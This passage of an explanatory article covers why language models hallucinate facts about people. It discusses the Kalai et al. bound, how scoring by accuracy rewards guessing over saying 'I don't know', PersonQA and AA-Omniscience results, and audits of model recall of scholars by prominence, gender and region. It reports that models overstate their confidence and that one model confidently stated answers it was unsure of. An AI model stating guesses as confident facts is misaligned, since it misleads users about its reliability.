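The last assumption rules out a model that avoids every error by replying "I don't know" about anyone it hasn't seen. Such a model would abstain more often than the training text does, so it would not be calibrated.

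Let s be the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else, w the number of possible wrong answers, n the number of training examples and d the calibration error. With a probability of at least 99%,

Error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − d

For birthdays, w is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term shrinks as the amount of data grows. If s is 20% and calibration is perfect, the minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with a million. With 10,000, the right-hand side is negative, so any error rate satisfies the bound. The often-quoted conclusion that a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear only once is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

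A more general theorem covers errors with other causes. An evaluator can use a model to sort statements into valid and invalid by checking whether the model gives each one a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a calibrated model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it missorts statements, minus a small correction. If a model can't reliably separate true statements from false ones for any reason, such as being badly suited to the task, it will therefore also generate false ones.

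### What the birthday bound leaves out

The bound is uninformative for facts that the training text repeats, such as Albert Einstein's birthday, which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't apply directly to facts that other information helps to predict. For example, the date of a physicist's first paper is more useful for guessing their year of birth than their birthday.

The bound doesn't explain invented references. A paper's title usually appears in several places, including its author's website and CV and the reference lists of other papers, so it should rarely appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

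Questions about a name that several people share, such as Dick Hanley, don't fit the framework either, because it scores a reply only by the question, not by which person the user meant.

The bound applies to a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce hallucinations, and this can change how often it abstains, so the share of birthdays that appear once in its training text isn't enough to predict the finished chatbot's error rate. According to Kalai and colleagues, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship between errors, facts that appear once in training, and calibration.

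### Objections and replies

Some researchers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable, and the title of the 2023 paper seems to imply the same. Kalai and colleagues reply that they are inevitable only for calibrated models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be poorly calibrated in their sense, but they think a finished model should be poorly calibrated in that sense too.

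Another objection is that better models with web search will eventually be able to answer almost every question, so the scoring of abstentions won't matter. OpenAI replies, in a blog post that shares its title with the 2025 paper *Why language models hallucinate*, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. For example, a private citizen's birthday may not be online. When a search fails, scoring by accuracy alone still rewards guessing over answering "I don't know".

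A more practical problem with open rubrics is that users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, but argue that when the penalty is hidden, a model can lose points just because its developers and the evaluator disagree about how cautious it should be.

Stating the penalty also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. Wei and colleagues asked models to give their confidence as a percentage and found that they consistently overstated it. Repeating a question 100 times was a better guide, since more frequent answers were more likely to be right. In the 2026 experiment, the prompt stated the scoring rule, but all four models still scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, unless they used the consistency method. They would have scored higher by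 answering "I don't know" to every question.

The experiments support the claim that scoring models by accuracy favours those that guess. They show which version of a model a developer would prefer on a given score, but not how developers trained or chose their models, so they don't establish how much of the hallucination in current models results from this scoring.

### PersonQA in 2025

PersonQA attracted attention in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published results for three models, all now old, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini.

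| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but had twice the hallucination rate. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones, but that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's small size, since smaller models know less about the world. Willison found the change from o1 to o3 interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines about hallucination.

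The system card doesn't specify whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones. The number of errors and abstentions depends on the answer:

| Model | Incorrect, if the rate covers all questions | Not attempted | Incorrect, if it covers attempted questions | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 37% | 9% | 44% |
| o3 | 33% | 8% | 29% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 16% | 33% | 31% |

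In the same card, OpenAI gives o4-mini a hallucination rate of 79% on SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues ran the model on SimpleQA, it got 77% of all questions wrong, or 79% of those it attempted, so OpenAI's figure fits slightly better as a share of attempted questions. The two-point difference is small enough that a change in the model or its settings could also explain it.

On either reading of the rate, o3 abstained much less than o1. If each error takes off one point, o1 would score 31 and o3 26 if the rate covers all questions, or 38 and 30 if it covers only attempted ones. So o3 has the higher accuracy but scores lower under a rule that many developers and evaluators now use.

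### Scores in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, is the most prominent current test that penalizes errors. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100 and abstentions count as zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the rise.

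Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, but with another denominator:

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

One definition of the hallucination rate is, among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Fable has the best net score, but its accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and 9% partially or not at all, so its hallucination rate on this definition is roughly 12/21, or 57%.

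Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining mainly the questions it would get wrong or by declining nearly every question, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy. OpenAI's blog post also lists as a misconception the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations.

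Developers report similar measures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. On a harder test in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%. If all its other answers were correct, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted.

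Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. The change from o1 to o3 was similar, though Anthropic's net score shows the effect of the extra errors.

Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. None of the scores above would show this if the answer was right.

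These tests give little information about how accurately models answer questions about people. Artificial Analysis divides its questions into six domains, including law, health and business, and has no separate score for questions about people. A model could be reliable on tax law and still make up people's birthdays. PersonQA was designed to measure errors about people more directly, but outsiders can't check the results because they don't have the questions.

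OpenAI's more recent reporting has drawn the same criticism. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gives barely any details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. A small difference between models means less when the test has fewer questions. An error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 100 questions and about 2 with 1,000.

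## How scores change with the person's prominence, the model and web search

Error rates for questions about people also depend on which people the evaluator asks about. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised 100,000 physicists listed in OpenAlex. Recognition was selective and inconsistent, and correlated strongly with citations and similar measures of scholarly impact.

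*Remembering Unequally*, the study of co-author lists, gives a rough figure for how much worse the models do with obscure people, which a correlation doesn't show. Ghazal Kalhor and Afra Mashhadi chose 1,600 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions, taking ten from the most cited quarter and ten from the least cited quarter of each combination. They dropped four whom they couldn't find in OpenAlex, then asked DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B to list each remaining researcher's co-authors without searching the web.

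The score is the share of a person's recorded co-authors whom the model names. It is a form of recall, so wrong names don't lower it.

All three models scored significantly higher on highly cited researchers. Kalhor and Mashhadi describe the gap as "bounded by a factor of two" but also as "at least twice", so "about double" is the safest reading. They suggest that the names of highly cited researchers appear more often in training data because reference lists repeat them.

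The true gap between highly and rarely cited researchers may be larger, because the study discarded replies in which the model declined to answer or gave a list that the record didn't support. For example, if the study had kept 90 of 100 replies about highly cited researchers, with an average score of 40%, and 50 of 100 about rarely cited ones, with an average of 20%, the ratio would be two. Counting the discarded replies as zero would lower the averages to 36% and 10% and raise the ratio to 3.6. Everyone in the sample also had a Google Scholar profile and more than 100 citations, so the study leaves out the most obscure researchers.

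The matching rule may exaggerate the gap. It compares only surnames and accepts a similarity above 0.6, so a model that names a Wang gets credit for a Yang (similarity 0.75). OpenAlex lists 172 co-authors per person on average and Google Scholar only 15. When the program checks names against OpenAlex, it divides by the smaller of the two counts, so for a person with average counts, a model needs only 15 matches among 172 names for full marks. That favours people with many co-authors, who also tend to be highly cited. But the relative gap was similar when the program used Google Scholar alone, so this advantage can't explain the whole gap.

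### Why a test of famous people overstates accuracy

If a model is more accurate about famous people, its score depends on the share of test questions about them. A model that gets 90% of claims right about famous people and 30% about everyone else would score 78% on a test in which 80% of the questions concern famous people. A user who asks mostly about colleagues, and about famous people only 20% of the time, would find 42% of its claims right. FActScore found a similarly large difference for ChatGPT, whose score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure.

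The scholar audits have a further problem, because they check only the people a model names. A model that had learned only 2,000 of the 468,090 author names in the APS data, fewer than one in 200, could still score 100% for existence by never naming anyone else. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing which physicists to ask about.

Requests for statistical twins come closer to testing models on obscure people, because the twin of a little-known physicist should also be little known. Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that the existence score averaged 81% and 87% for twins of the two famous physicists, compared with 69% and 62% for twins of the two chosen at random. The average difference is about 18 points, but it is based on only four reference people.

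### Gender and region

*AI and Scientific Knowledge*, a summary by one of Liu's co-authors, reports that the three models were significantly better at recognising men and at recognising scientists at Western institutions. It attributes the gaps partly to Wikipedia, whose coverage has similar gaps.

Differences in prominence can produce such a gap even if a model treats men and women identically. Suppose a model recognises 80% of highly cited physicists and 20% of the rest, whatever their gender. If 30% of the men in a sample are highly cited but only 15% of the women, it will recognise 38% of the men and 29% of the women. Comparing men and women with equal citations would remove this nine-point gap. But the women would still be less likely to appear in the model's answers, so the unadjusted gap matters too.

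Some tests partly control for prominence by design. In *Evaluating LLMs for gender disparities in notable persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won Nobel Prizes and Oscars and who had founded various start-ups. The Oscar questions control for prominence best, because every year has a best actor and a best actress, and the two awards have equal standing. The Nobel winners are mostly men, and the researchers had to infer the founders' gender from their first names.

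GPT-3.5's answers showed gender differences across the three lists. GPT-4 did better, but differences remained, particularly in how often it declined to answer. Both models are now obsolete, but a model that declines more often when the answer is a woman can still give users less information about women, even if it is equally accurate about the men and women it names.

Other evidence suggests that prominence matters more than group membership. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that models strongly favour highly cited papers when they write reference lists, while their biases by gender, ethnicity and country are weaker than those in human citations. In an earlier study of co-authors, Kalhor and Mashhadi found no gender bias in the names that models gave, but Asian and White names appeared too often and the models were more accurate about researchers in those groups.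 Barolo and colleagues found too few Asian scientists in their physics audit. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kalhor and Mashhadi asked for a particular person's co-authors, while Barolo and colleagues let the model choose anyone.

*Remembering Unequally* separates prominence from region better than most studies because it compares highly cited and rarely cited researchers within each region. The advantage of being highly cited disappeared in clinical medicine, in sub-Saharan Africa for DeepSeek R1 and in North Africa for Mixtral. Kalhor and Mashhadi interpret these exceptions as more balanced representation, but a model with little information about anyone in a region would also show no gap. Each citation group had only about 100 researchers per region, before any replies were discarded, so the test could also have missed a modest difference.

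Comparisons between regions are harder to interpret because the researchers from Oceania, Europe and North America had the highest median citation counts. A higher score for Europe than for North Africa could reflect citations, region or both.

### Model family, size and reasoning

The existence scores of the 22 models in LLMScholarBench range from 63% to 93%. The table groups the models by family and also shows the share of requests for which they produced a usable list.

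| Family | Models | Existence score | Usable lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 | 91–93% | 65–77% |
| Gemini | 2 | 90–91% | 71–73% |
| gpt-oss | 2 | 88–90% | 43–61% |
| Grok | 1 | 87% | 73% |
| Mistral | 2 | 83–85% | 100% |
| Llama | 6 | 68–85% | 89–100% |
| Gemma | 2 | 68–83% | 87–100% |
| Qwen | 5 | 63–87% | 63–84% |

Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, have the eight highest existence scores. The ten reasoning models average 88%, ten points higher than the other 12 models. But they produced usable lists for only 68% of requests, compared with 94% for the others. Skipping the prompts about twins can raise a model's existence score by about eight points, so much of the ten-point gap may come from unanswered requests.

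Reasoning may also help directly, judging by two Qwen3 models of similar size. The 32B model, which reasons, scored 85%, while the 30B model, which doesn't, scored 63%. Their shares of usable lists were 76% and 84%, so skipped requests are unlikely to explain the 22-point gap. But reasoning isn't the only difference between them, because the 30B model uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each word it produces and the 32B model uses all of them.

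The advantage of proprietary models is even less certain. The "proprietary" group contains only the two Gemini models, which Espín-Noboa and Méndez queried two months before the rest. The "open" group includes Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Medium 3, which are also proprietary. The Gemini models lead the other 20 by nine points on average, but both are reasoning models, and their lead over the eight other reasoning models is only three points.

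The existence score did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 15 points higher than the 12-billion version, but the 405-billion version of Llama 3.1 scored three points lower than the 70-billion version. Qwen3 8B scored 18 points higher than the 235-billion version, though only the smaller one reasons. The average for small models also includes Grok 4 Fast, whose size is unknown. Espín-Noboa and Méndez acknowledge that training data and safety policies differ between groups, and they don't treat any of these comparisons as causal.

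Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues also found that reasoning models gave more accurate answers but refused more often. They tested 43 models, from the tiny SmolLM2 to Llama 4 Maverick, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Of these, larger models generally did better, and proprietary ones did slightly better than open ones. But the researchers compressed the open models to save computing power, which may have made them less accurate.

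These models are several generations behind the best ones of late 2026. Given how much the best net score on AA-Omniscience rose in a year, current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 would probably do better in the scholar audits too. It is harder to predict whether the gap in scores between famous and obscure people has narrowed.

### Temperature and restricted prompts

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2, with three replies per prompt for most models and one for Gemini. Higher temperatures generally lowered the existence score and produced fewer usable lists, though the Gemini models' results changed little. The Llama 3 models kept producing usable lists up to a temperature of 1.0, but produced far fewer above that.

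Higher temperatures also made the names vary more between replies, but the lists didn't become more diverse. The people on them had publication records similar to those of people on earlier lists.

Adding restrictions to the prompt changed the lists more. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried 12 restrictions on a request for 100 top experts, such as listing only women, equal numbers from each ethnic group, or only people with fewer than 1,000 citations. Asking for equal numbers by gender or ethnicity made the lists more balanced in that respect. A general request for diversity improved only the gender balance, and fewer of the names it produced were in the record.

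The especially low existence scores for lists of only women or only Black scientists may partly reflect prominence. Suppose women make up one in ten of the 1,000 most cited physicists. A model asked for 100 women would have to draw on all 1,000, while a model asked for 100 men would need only the top 111 or so. To isolate the effect of gender, an evaluator would have to ask for about 11 women for every 100 men, or compare men and women with similar citation counts.

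Restrictions also led to more refusals, so the average existence scores before and after a restriction may cover different sets of replies.

### Web search with Gemini 2.5

Espín-Noboa and Méndez ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with and without Google's built-in search. Search made little difference to whether the names existed, with at most modest gains in the existence score. With search, Flash produced fewer usable lists on every task. Pro did too, except when the prompt asked for twins of politicians or fictional people. On those prompts, Pro with search refused more often but also produced more usable lists, and slightly more of the names existed.

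This test may understate the value of search for two reasons. The models already scored 90% and 91%, so they had little room to improve. The APS data also end in 2020, so a model would lose marks if its search found a newer physicist.

Search helped much more in OpenAI's 2025 test of biographies, where it cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7%. The error rate without search was higher in that test, and answers were checked against the web. A biography also gives the model an obvious search term, the person's name, whereas no single page is likely to list the early-career physicists who have published in APS journals.

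With web search, the people listed were slightly more alike in their publication records and less diverse in gender and ethnicity, probably because senior scientists at well-known institutions are easier to find online. Combining search with restricted prompts rarely helped. For example, when the prompt asked only for Black scientists, adding search lowered the existence score and produced more repeated names.

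### How much depends on the model and how much on the prompt

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in each score comes from the model and how much from each part of the prompt. The model's share is roughly the proportion by which squared errors shrink when you predict each reply's score from its model's average instead of the overall average. They used a version of this measure called omega squared, which corrects for how a factor with many options, such as the 43 models, can appear important by chance.

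| Score | Model's share | Most important part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Usable replies | 41% | None with a notable effect |
| Refusals | 37% | None with a notable effect |
| Consistency between runs | 25% | None with a notable effect |
| Field | 2–6% | Number of names (24%) |
| Career stage | 2–6% | Junior or senior (31%) |
| Location | 2–6% | The asker's country (22%) |

The model has the most influence on whether a reply is usable, while the prompt has more influence on whether the people fit the request. The language of the prompt and whether the asker was a student or a recruiter hardly mattered. The asker's country had some effect beyond location. Prompts set in South Africa produced more names that weren't in the record, and those set in Ecuador or Japan had field scores about 7 points lower than those set in Germany.

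The requested discipline affected the field score less than the number of names did. The score was about 12 points higher for biology than for physics, but it fell by 42 points when the model was asked for ten people instead of one. The number of names had little effect on the share of people in the top third for publications or citations, which is some evidence against the explanation that longer lists fit worse because the model runs out of famous people. But a third of all scholars is a very broad group, so the longer lists could still have moved from stars to moderately successful researchers.

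Models can differ substantially in accuracy even when the model accounts for a small share of the variance in scores. Suppose two models give one name per reply, and 80% of one model's names exist compared with 90% of the other's. Each reply scores either 0% or 100%, so knowing which model wrote it barely helps predict the score. The model accounts for only 2% of the variance, although the first model gives twice as many names that fail the check.

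The shares also depend on the options the researchers chose. If they had asked for one, two or three names instead of one, five or ten, the number of names would probably have accounted for a smaller share. Testing only the best models would likewise have left less variation between models.

These results suggest that someone looking for a biologist may be more likely to get a person in that field by asking for a single name than by switching to another model. But asking for one name ten times is a poor substitute for asking for a list of ten, because the model may name the same person every time.
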